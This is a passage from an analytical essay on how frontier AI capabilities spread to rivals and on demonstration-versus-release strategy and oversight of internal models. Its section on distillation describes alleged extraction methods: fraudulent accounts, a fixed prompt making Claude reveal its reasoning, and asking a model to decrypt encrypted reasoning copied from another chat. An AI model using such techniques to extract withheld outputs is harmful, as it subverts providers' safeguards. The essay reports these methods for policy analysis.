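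Individual products also varied widely around the averages. For about half of them, imitation took either less than 40% as long as the original work or longer than it. For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as invention. In many of those cases, the innovator's patents did not disclose know-how it had gained from long experience with similar products.

In a later survey of 100 American firms, Mansfield found that rivals generally learned of a company's decision to develop something within 12 to 18 months, and learned in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. A company that revealed only that its product worked could therefore expect to keep the details secret for about a year. AI companies probably have less time, since their staff change jobs often and their products change every few months.

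### People who talk and people who leave

Know-how is hard to write down, so it mostly travels with people. An engineer who joins a competitor brings parts of the recipe and knowledge of which ideas failed and which details matter. In the model of the research race, this mainly raises the success rate, λ. It also raises p, the company's belief, because the new employee has seen the recipe work. This can happen even if the old employer releases nothing. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and several of them had worked on GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model at the time, so they already knew what a large language model could do.

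Nobody has a good estimate of how much time laboratories save by hiring each other's researchers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on whether companies with little computing power can compete, points out that researchers move in both directions, so a leading laboratory also gains from its rivals' staff. Researchers tend to move to the richest companies because they pay more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Staff movement probably spreads secrets quickly among the large American companies and more slowly from them to China.

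Conversations leak less information than employees who change labs. A researcher at a party might let slip that a method works, or which family of methods to try, but is unlikely to recite a training recipe. A footnote in Epoch AI's essay includes gossip of this sort, that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of the o1 announcement. If the story is true, Anthropic must already have had nearly everything it needed. It would also show that a rival's release date can come long after it caught up, because Anthropic didn't release a reasoning model until February 2025, more than five months after o1-preview.

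### Stolen files

A rival that steals the weights gets the capability without doing the research, although it needs chips to run the model and may still not know how to train a better one. Stolen code or design notes are less useful at first, but they also help the rival build its next model.

A model is worth most to a thief before its release. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models, which anyone can download, have recently matched the best closed models about four months after those came out. If a company holds a finished model for three months before releasing it, a thief who takes the weights on release day gains about four months over someone who waits for an equally good open model, while one who takes them when training ends gains about seven. Delaney and Acharya similarly write that a country wanting to go from fast follower to leader would have to steal internal models "hot off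 the GPU racks".

They also give some idea of how secure these models were in 2025. The research organisation RAND had described five levels of security for AI developers. The lowest is enough to stop hobbyists, and the highest would withstand the world's most capable attackers. Google said its protection for Gemini 2.5 was in line with the second level. That July an employee of the US Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. This access would have let an outsider query models that the public could not use, but would not in itself have given them the weights.

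An undiscovered theft leaves no public record, so a short list of known incidents is poor evidence that theft is rare. Still, most companies that match a new model probably do not do it by theft. Several usually match it within months, with models of different sizes and designs.

### Published methods

A company can publish a paper that describes its whole method without releasing the model. The paper affects λ, and also p if the results are convincing. However, developers decide what goes into their papers, and leading companies now leave out most of what a competitor would want.

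Published science also takes time to have an effect. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to track how ideas spread through the American economy. Between firms, the most common lag was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology, so published science spread about 50% faster. That ratio is more useful here than the number of years, because AI researchers read each other's papers within days.

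GPT-3 is the classic case of a published method in AI. OpenAI described its design, size and training data in a 2020 paper but kept the weights. Ben Cottier, a researcher who studied how similar models spread, found in 2022 that it took about two years before anyone could freely download an equivalent. He thought a lack of computing power had held the followers back most, followed by a lack of engineering expertise. They were slow even though they had both an existence proof and a fairly full description. The same two leaks might produce a much faster response today, now that many more companies own the chips and employ people who have trained such models.

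### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation can start only when outsiders get access to a model. In the strict sense, a student model learns from the probabilities the teacher model assigns to every possible next token. An outside competitor normally sees only the finished text and trains on that.

Distillation does not need very much text. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). It attributed more than 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax. Epoch AI estimates that 10 million exchanges could yield about 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as the R1 experiment used.

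Some of the alleged requests went beyond copying answers. DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished response. They also asked it to grade work against a list of criteria, which gives a developer a reward for reinforcement learning. OpenAI had withheld that part of the o1 method, but a rival with access to a good enough model can have the model do the grading.

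Anthropic also says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax could not have done this if Anthropic had announced the model without releasing it.

The later allegations are much larger. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) summarises a report in which Anthropic named seven Chinese laboratories. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, peaking at almost 3 million a day. Alibaba's operators allegedly added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude reveal its reasoning before answering. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own users' requests to Claude, and that Moonshot's users believed the replies came from its Kimi model. Zhipu tried to extract cybersecurity skills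 from Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, but found its defences harder to get past and targeted an older model.

OpenAI made its own accusation on 30 September. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Accuses Kimi Operator China's Moonshot AI Of Copying AI Model Reasoning* explains one of the techniques. OpenAI sends users its models' reasoning in encrypted form. The operators copied this encrypted text from one conversation and asked the model in another to decrypt it and write it out. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but could not tell whether all the operators were working together.

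Moonshot has previously denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China has threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain its AI models. The accusers took the numbers from their own records, and they compete with the companies they name. Anthropic also uses the episode to argue for American export controls on chips, which it already supported. The accounts may still be true, and Anthropic says other companies saw the same operators on their platforms, but outsiders can't check the accounts.

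Even exact counts would measure how hard the Chinese companies tried, not how much they gained. The American agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector.

In its essay, Epoch AI estimates that distillation lets a company get close to the frontier with several times less computation, which narrows a tenfold gap in computing power without closing it. It bases this on a few scattered comparisons and calls its conclusion a weak guess. Small distilled models perform much worse than the models they learn from. The smallest model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers solved 29% of the AIME problems, compared with R1's 80%. A company that wants a model to reason well in many different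 settings also has to run its own reinforcement learning, with its own practice tasks.

New defences against distillation may provide better evidence. Anthropic says that its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, as IBTimes UK reports, and anonymous sources claim that DeepSeek and Moonshot responded by turning to OpenAI's Astra. If distillation is the core of the strategy, Chinese models should fall further behind once several American companies have defences that work. If they don't, their developers must be getting most of their progress elsewhere. The test would be imperfect because a company can also buy other people's conversations with a model, which Martindale points out is much harder to stop.

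### How far behind the followers are

Several organisations measure how long open-weight models take to reach the level of closed ones. Epoch AI uses an index that combines many benchmarks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares models on cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software flaws and attacking a simulated company network. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists other estimates.

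| Who measured it | What they measured | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
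| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

The lag depends on the task, and the trend is unclear. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says that the general gap widened slightly between October 2025 and spring 2026, while AISI found that the cybersecurity gap was narrowing. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its results. Benchmarks may also understate the lag. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, despite the excitement about it, but that newer open models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that earn Anthropic its money.

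These lags measure how long followers took to match the leader, so they cannot show what would have happened without the leader. Epoch AI assumes that a new training run takes about three months. With a four-month lag, a developer that started on the day of the release would have one month to work out the method. Most followers must have started earlier or, like DeepSeek with V3, already had a strong model that needed only further training.

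Catching up also seems to take less computation than going first. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about a tenth of the computation behind o1, although its figure for o1 is speculative. RoseTTAFold took about half as much as AlphaFold 2 but was less accurate. A follower saves computation by avoiding the leader's dead ends, by using better algorithms developed since, and perhaps by distillation. Only some of this saving comes from knowing that the capability is possible.

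Mythos may eventually provide a cleaner test, because Anthropic showed what it could do in April 2026 but let few people use it. GLM-5.3 came out by late August and matched the cybersecurity frontier of six or seven months earlier, before Mythos. But only about four months had passed since Anthropic's announcement, and open developers have often taken longer to match models they could use, so GLM-5.3's lag behind Mythos is little evidence either way.

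### Rivals who would have got there anyway

In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that independent discovery by several people is the normal pattern in science, and that discovery by only one person needs explaining. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 cases of independent discovery, most involving two discoverers. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Merton thought such cases were undercounted, because a scientist who learns that someone else has published a result often abandons the work and never reports how close it was.

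If AI follows the same pattern, much of what looks like leakage is independent discovery by rivals who read the same papers, buy the same chips and try the next obvious idea at about the same time. Google's olympiad gold and DeepSeek's early reinforcement learning algorithm both look like examples of this. In that case, existence proofs and all other leaks speed up followers only slightly.

Merton's argument is weaker when an attempt is expensive. Darwin could think about evolution without anyone's approval, but a researcher who wants to test an idea on thousands of chips has to persuade an executive. Several people may have the idea independently while none of them gets the budget. Merton's cases also show only that many discoveries were made independently by more than one person, not how long the second discovery would have taken if the first discoverer had kept quiet.

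Epoch AI calls the effect of an existence proof the "four minute mile" effect, after the running record that people had thought was out of reach until Roger Bannister broke it in 1954. When laboratories see what a competitor has done, they realise they can do it too and put more effort into it. Epoch AI accepts that this happens but doubts that all the ways of copying innovations can make up for a tenfold difference in computing power. Economists have found that such spillovers have moderate effects. In one estimate that Epoch AI cites, when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%, a firm's own market value rises by 2% to 3%.

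### When the news helps most

We can use the model of the research race to compare an existence proof with a method leak for rivals who start with different beliefs. With the same costs and rewards as before, suppose a modest hint raises the success rate from 0.5 a year to 0.75 and a full recipe raises it to 2. To separate the effects, suppose neither comes with evidence that it worked. The table gives the chance that a rival capable of matching the leader does so within three years.

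| Rival's starting belief (p) | No leak | Existence proof only | Modest hint only | Full recipe only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 78% | 15% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 78% | 64% | 89% |
| 0.9 | 78% | 78% | 89% | 99% |

The existence proof most helps the company that starts at 0.3, because that company would not otherwise have begun. It even helps that company slightly more than the full recipe does, because the company doubts an unproven recipe and gives up on it after eight months. For the company that starts at 0.9, the existence proof does not help within three years, but a modest hint does. A real recipe usually comes with evidence that it worked, which would make it the most useful leak in every row.

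The next table sets out which leaks are available for a model that the public can use and for one that it can't.

| Channel | What it carries | Acts mainly on | Released model | Unreleased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence proof | News that it works | Belief and effort | Anyone can check it | Rivals may doubt it |
| Conversation | Rumours and hints | Belief, sometimes success rate | Open | Open |
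| Staff who leave | Recipe, dead ends, know-how | Success rate | Open | Open |
| Theft | Weights, code, design notes | Success rate, or replaces research | Open | Open, and worth more |
| Publication | As much method as the company chooses | Success rate and belief | Usually partial | Possible, but up to the company |
| Distillation | Examples of good answers | Success rate | Open from the first day | Only through testers and partners |
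| Independent discovery | Nothing | Shortens the wait without any leak | Same | Same |

Withholding a model mostly prevents distillation, the best documented of the method leaks. This makes the existence proof more important relative to other leaks, but departing staff and thieves can still reveal more than the news of a result does. The existence proof is the main leak only if the company secures the weights and retains the people who know the recipe. That is easiest soon after a result, when few people know the details and none of them has had time to change jobs.

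The method also has to be widely known already. When the ingredients are in published papers, a departing engineer has less to add.

Finally, the rivals must be able to do the work but doubt that it will succeed. The companies with the most chips rarely doubt that a larger training run will be worthwhile. They are more likely to doubt a known method that did badly in small trials and would be expensive to try at full size. DeepSeek was in that position with reinforcement learning. A company that already has the method may gain more from the news that it works than from a leaked description of it.

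## Showing a capability compared with releasing a model

A company that demonstrates a model without selling it gives rivals the news that the capability is achievable, a score to aim for and often a hint about the method. Selling the model gives them several other things:

- Anyone can test it, so even suspicious rivals soon know whether the company's claims are true.
- Rivals can train their own models on its answers.
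- Their engineers can use it to write code and run experiments.
- Its sales show how much customers will pay for such a model.
- The revenue helps the leader pay for its next training run, which raises the level everyone else has to match.
- Rivals' customers can switch to it, which forces a response.

ChatGPT shows how much these additions can matter. Google learned almost nothing about feasibility from it, because Google's researchers had invented the transformer and the company already had an unreleased chat model. Google still reacted strongly to the release. In a 2023 interview, Amodei suggested that this reaction might be "ten times more important than anything else" in the acceleration that followed. He was arguing that Anthropic had not caused the acceleration, so he had a reason to stress what other companies did.

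In the model of the research race, this is a change in V, the value of success. Suppose a company is certain it could build a chat model but thinks the sales would be worth only 3. Its expected return is 1.5 a year, less than the 2 that the work costs. A demonstration doesn't change this, because the company already knows it could build the model. If a competitor then releases a product that attracts millions of customers, the company might raise its estimate to 10, which makes the return 5, and start work.

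Investors may need less than a full release. A commenter in *Anthropic core views on AI safety*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, recalled that Claude was in limited public deployment about a month before Google invested in Anthropic. If that is right, Google invested when only a limited group could use the model.

### How the split depends on what rivals believe

The model can also show how much of the effect comes from demonstration and how much from release when demand is not in doubt. Suppose a demonstration makes a rival certain that it can match the leader. Suppose a release also raises the rival's success rate from 0.5 to 0.75 a year, because the rival can train on the released model's answers and use that model for coding. The table gives the chance that the rival matches the leader within three years, if it is able to.

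| Rival's starting belief (p) | No news | Demonstration | Release | Share of the gain from the demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 78% | 89% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 78% | 89% | 79% |
| 0.9 | 78% | 78% | 89% | None |

The figure of 0.75 is invented, and a larger one would give release a bigger share.

More rivals are now in the bottom row than when large language models were new. Anthropic describes how several members of its founding team worked out in 2019 how an AI model's performance improves with the computation used to train it, and then led the effort to train GPT-3. They had good reason to expect a bigger model to be better before anyone had built one, and many of their competitors didn't. By 2026 the large companies were all planning bigger training runs, so they already expected a competitor's bigger model to be better. When an advance comes from scale, a leader therefore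 helps its rivals mostly when it releases the model.

The exception is a result that depends on a method rivals doubt, as DeepSeek had reason to doubt reinforcement learning after its small experiments. Rivals may also be sure that a bigger model would be better but unsure that they can afford it. In that case, a demonstration helps them only if they also learn the cost.

The frontier moves when a company finishes training a better model, even if rivals never hear about it. The company can then use that model to help build the next one. Training the best models and releasing weaker ones therefore slows the field less than it appears to.

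### What Anthropic said about the frontier

Many people thought Anthropic had such a policy. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, Anthropic said that it generally didn't publish research on making AI more capable because it did not want to speed up progress. It also aimed to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities (even without publication)". It had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It was now deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

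In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the essay, Matuschak complains that the essay does not discuss how the company's actions would affect other laboratories. That is a little harsh, since the essay's remark about demonstrations plainly concerns them, but the essay does not estimate the size of the effect.

Some people heard something stronger in private. Gwern Branwen, a writer known for his essays on scaling, had a long conversation with Amodei in late October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. He recalled coming away thinking that Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, release only its second-best, and wait for someone else to raise the level before catching up. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, reportedly also believed that the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier. In a March 2022 podcast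 interview, Amodei had said that Anthropic shouldn't build models far bigger than other companies' or stir up excitement about them.

For a while Anthropic's releases fitted this account, since Claude 2 was clearly weaker than GPT-4. Then in March 2024 Anthropic launched Claude 3 and said the model outperformed its competitors. When asked whether it had a policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art, Anthropic said it did not, and that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond the state of the art at release.

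Anthropic's defenders said that it had never made a commitment. One employee had looked into the company's strategy before joining and understood it as thinking carefully about when to release models, which left room for advancing the state of the art. In September 2023 Anthropic had also adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, which bases each release on the harm the model could do, regardless of what other companies have released, so Anthropic can't excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a competitor's. Others thought the argument mattered little because Claude 3 barely beat GPT-4, which was a year old.

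The critics mainly complained that Anthropic had gained from the impression and never corrected it. People worried about an AI race were more willing to work for or support the company if they thought it was not racing. Meanwhile, a leaked investor pitch predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". *What could be more topical on the EAF*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the company's ethics, includes the charge that its leaders repeatedly implied they would release only second-best models, then released frontier ones without acknowledging a change.

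Gwern did not think the pitch contradicted the policy, because a company can be far ahead without selling its best model. If two companies each hold a better model in reserve, a newcomer that spends $10 billion to match what they sell must expect them to cut prices or release the better models, and either could ruin it. This deters the newcomer only if it knows or suspects that those models exist, so in this case a demonstration without a release would discourage rivals by lowering what they can expect to gain from second place. A sceptic replied that investors would hardly pay billions to a company that had promised never to sell anything much better than its main competitor's product.

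The evidence consists of people's memories of private conversations on one side and the company's denial on the other. Some Anthropic employees have described staying behind the public frontier as an early priority but never a commitment. That seems the most likely explanation, and it would account for both the impression of a commitment and the denial.

Holding back a release mattered most in 2022, when nobody knew how many people wanted to talk to a language model. If Anthropic had released Claude soon after training it, the rush that followed ChatGPT might have started up to about six months earlier. Anthropic gave up money and attention to avoid that, and deserves some credit. One critic agreed that companies should get credit for acting against their incentives, but warned that an act isn't good just because worse ones were available. Training Claude could have sped up the race, though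 launching it would have sped it up more. By the time of Claude 3, ChatGPT had already proved the demand, so holding back a slightly better model would have achieved much less.

### What the companies said in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic again had a model it would not release, but this time it announced the model publicly. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a "striking leap" in benchmark scores and said the size of the increase led it not to make the model generally available. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the 244-page card was the first Anthropic had published for a model that was not commercially available.

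The reasons Anthropic gave were about misuse. Less than three months later, it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). A product manager told Fortune that the company did so because it felt more confident in its safeguards (*Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public*, 2026). A company trying to avoid speeding up rivals would have handled Mythos differently, for instance by not publishing its scores.

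By the autumn, employees were asking whether their companies should release such models at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported their concerns, drawing on more than two dozen sources. Some wanted future frontier models kept for internal use and some wanted training to stop, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Anthropic's spokesperson as replying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe"; the spokesperson also said that the company might hold models back even at a cost to itself. During the same weeks, while releases were in question, an Anthropic mathematician demonstrated an unreleased version of Claude by presenting a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had built with it.

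Amodei (2026) came closest that November to discussing the effect on competitors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which good safety practices win recruits and customers and other companies copy those practices to compete. Amodei says the strategy works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field", and that Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its lead to manage this tension.

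This strategy gives a company a reason to produce existence proofs, because recruits and customers can't reward a lead they haven't heard of. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that racing towards superintelligence pushes others to race too. He also points to Amodei's concession that the strategy works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. If second place gives a company most of the influence, it has less reason to take first.

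Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed the early training of its next model from November to January. The postponement matters more to rivals, because they can hear about an unreleased model through a leak or a famous proof, but only once it has been trained. Amodei wrote of "costly delays". Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, so it now has shareholders who want to see new products. Its value reached $2 trillion on the first day of trading but had since fallen to about $1.3 trillion.

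When Amodei writes about keeping information from competitors, he mostly means methods. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* says he wants stronger protection against model theft and measures against unauthorised distillation, mainly to keep China behind. This focus makes sense if most serious rivals are already convinced better models are possible.

### Four ways to limit what rivals hear

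A company could avoid giving rivals an existence proof by keeping a model secret, but then nobody outside the company could check whether the model was dangerous. Delaney and Acharya argue that internal models need oversight because they are the first to acquire skills such as hacking, and because a faulty one can corrupt the models it helps to build. They point out that a laboratory handling dangerous pathogens isn't exempt from oversight merely because it sells nothing.

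Secrecy also keeps a warning from people who need one. Delaney and Acharya suggest using the months before a release as an "adaptation buffer", in which cybersecurity firms, for example, use the new model to fix software before attackers get anything similar. Anthropic did this with Mythos, but it involved more than 40 organisations, too many to expect secrecy from. Even if a company instead reported each flaw to the affected software maker without explaining how it found it, thousands of such reports would soon reveal that it had a model capable of finding them.

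The table compares full secrecy with some compromises.

| Arrangement | What rivals learn | Who can check the model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full secrecy | Nothing, unless it leaks | Only the company | Careless companies can hide too |
| Confidential reports to a government or embedded evaluators | Little, unless they talk or publish | A few trained outsiders | The public has to trust them |
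| Disclosure after a delay | Everything, some months later | Everyone, but late | Harm may come first |
| Public report of risks without scores | That something dangerous works | Everyone, but only roughly | Outsiders can't test the claim |

Keeping a result quiet delays only rivals who doubt it can be achieved. If a sceptic won't begin until it hears the news, six months of secrecy makes it start six months later, but a competitor already at work isn't delayed. A leak ends the benefit early, as Anthropic found when its draft announcement of Mythos got out.

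A company that reports its model's risks without publishing scores still gives rivals an existence proof, because saying that the model has become dangerous at hacking implies that such a model can be built. Rivals learn less from this than from a table of results. They have no number to aim for and are more likely to dismiss the claim as hype. But the officials the report is supposed to warn are also more likely to dismiss it.

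The most developed of these compromises is embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within the company with much the same access as its staff. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls them the key to making any promise to slow down verifiable. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) notes that Amodei also conceded that Anthropic's risk reports, though hundreds of pages long, leave the company choosing "what to include and omit".

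In October 2026, Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, company computers, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as compute and training information, is commercially sensitive. The evaluators see far more than the public does and then publish their conclusions.

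Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval. Only METR has the highest level. Anthropic can make METR remove details in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can tell the public if it thinks a removal was unjustified.

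These rules protect methods much better than they protect the fact that a model has succeeded. The protected categories include customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Architecture is the most sensitive for competition. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* says Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies. It adds that even METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects can't see the team's work. Model capabilities are not on the list. If METR concludes that an internal model has reached a dangerous level of skill, it can apparently publish that conclusion, and rivals will read it.

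Zvi thinks companies have already given less access than promised because they want to hide intellectual property. Some of this is unavoidable, since an evaluator who knew the whole recipe could take it to another company as easily as a departing engineer could.

### Who has to be told about an internal model

Most legal duties begin when a company puts a model on the market. The preamble to the European Union's AI Act exempts models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. It is unclear whether a model that helps build the company's next product would qualify. Companies that follow the EU's code of practice send the European Commission's AI Office a safety report on each of their most capable models, generally before selling the model in Europe, but publish a summary at most.

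California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, goes further on internal use. The largest developers must publish a safety framework that covers the risks of using their models internally. They must also send a state office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from such use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so competitors can't request them. Developers must publish a report on a particular model only when they deploy it.

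The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* (2026) lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency bills that Anthropic backed, and says Amodei no longer thinks they are enough. He wants qualified third parties to test models and a government agency with the power to block dangerous ones. In November he added that risk assessments should cover models used inside the major laboratories.

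Confidential reporting is the best safeguard against careless companies using the argument for secrecy to conceal unsafe models. A company might say it was keeping quiet to avoid starting a race while it ran an unsafe model on its own servers. The public first heard of one unreleased OpenAI model through the attack on Hugging Face. If a company has to tell a government office or an evaluator about such a model, it can keep the news from its rivals while someone outside the company knows about the danger.

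But the reports are only as good as what the companies put in them. Zvi notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it, and he takes this as a sign that companies will submit one framework to satisfy the law and actually follow another. State law also doesn't constrain laboratories in China. And a government can be a competitor. An official who reads that a company has built a powerful cyberweapon has proof that it can be done, and may conclude that the country needs more of them.

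Companies that want to slow down together face a similar difficulty, because they can't agree on a limit without revealing how far along they are. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on its pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, and Altman said he hoped the field could agree on "common limits", according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026). A rival can use figures like these as a scaling chart to decide how much computation to buy. Evaluators working inside several companies could compare the figures privately instead, but they would then know more about the frontier than any of the companies did, and every company would want to hire them.
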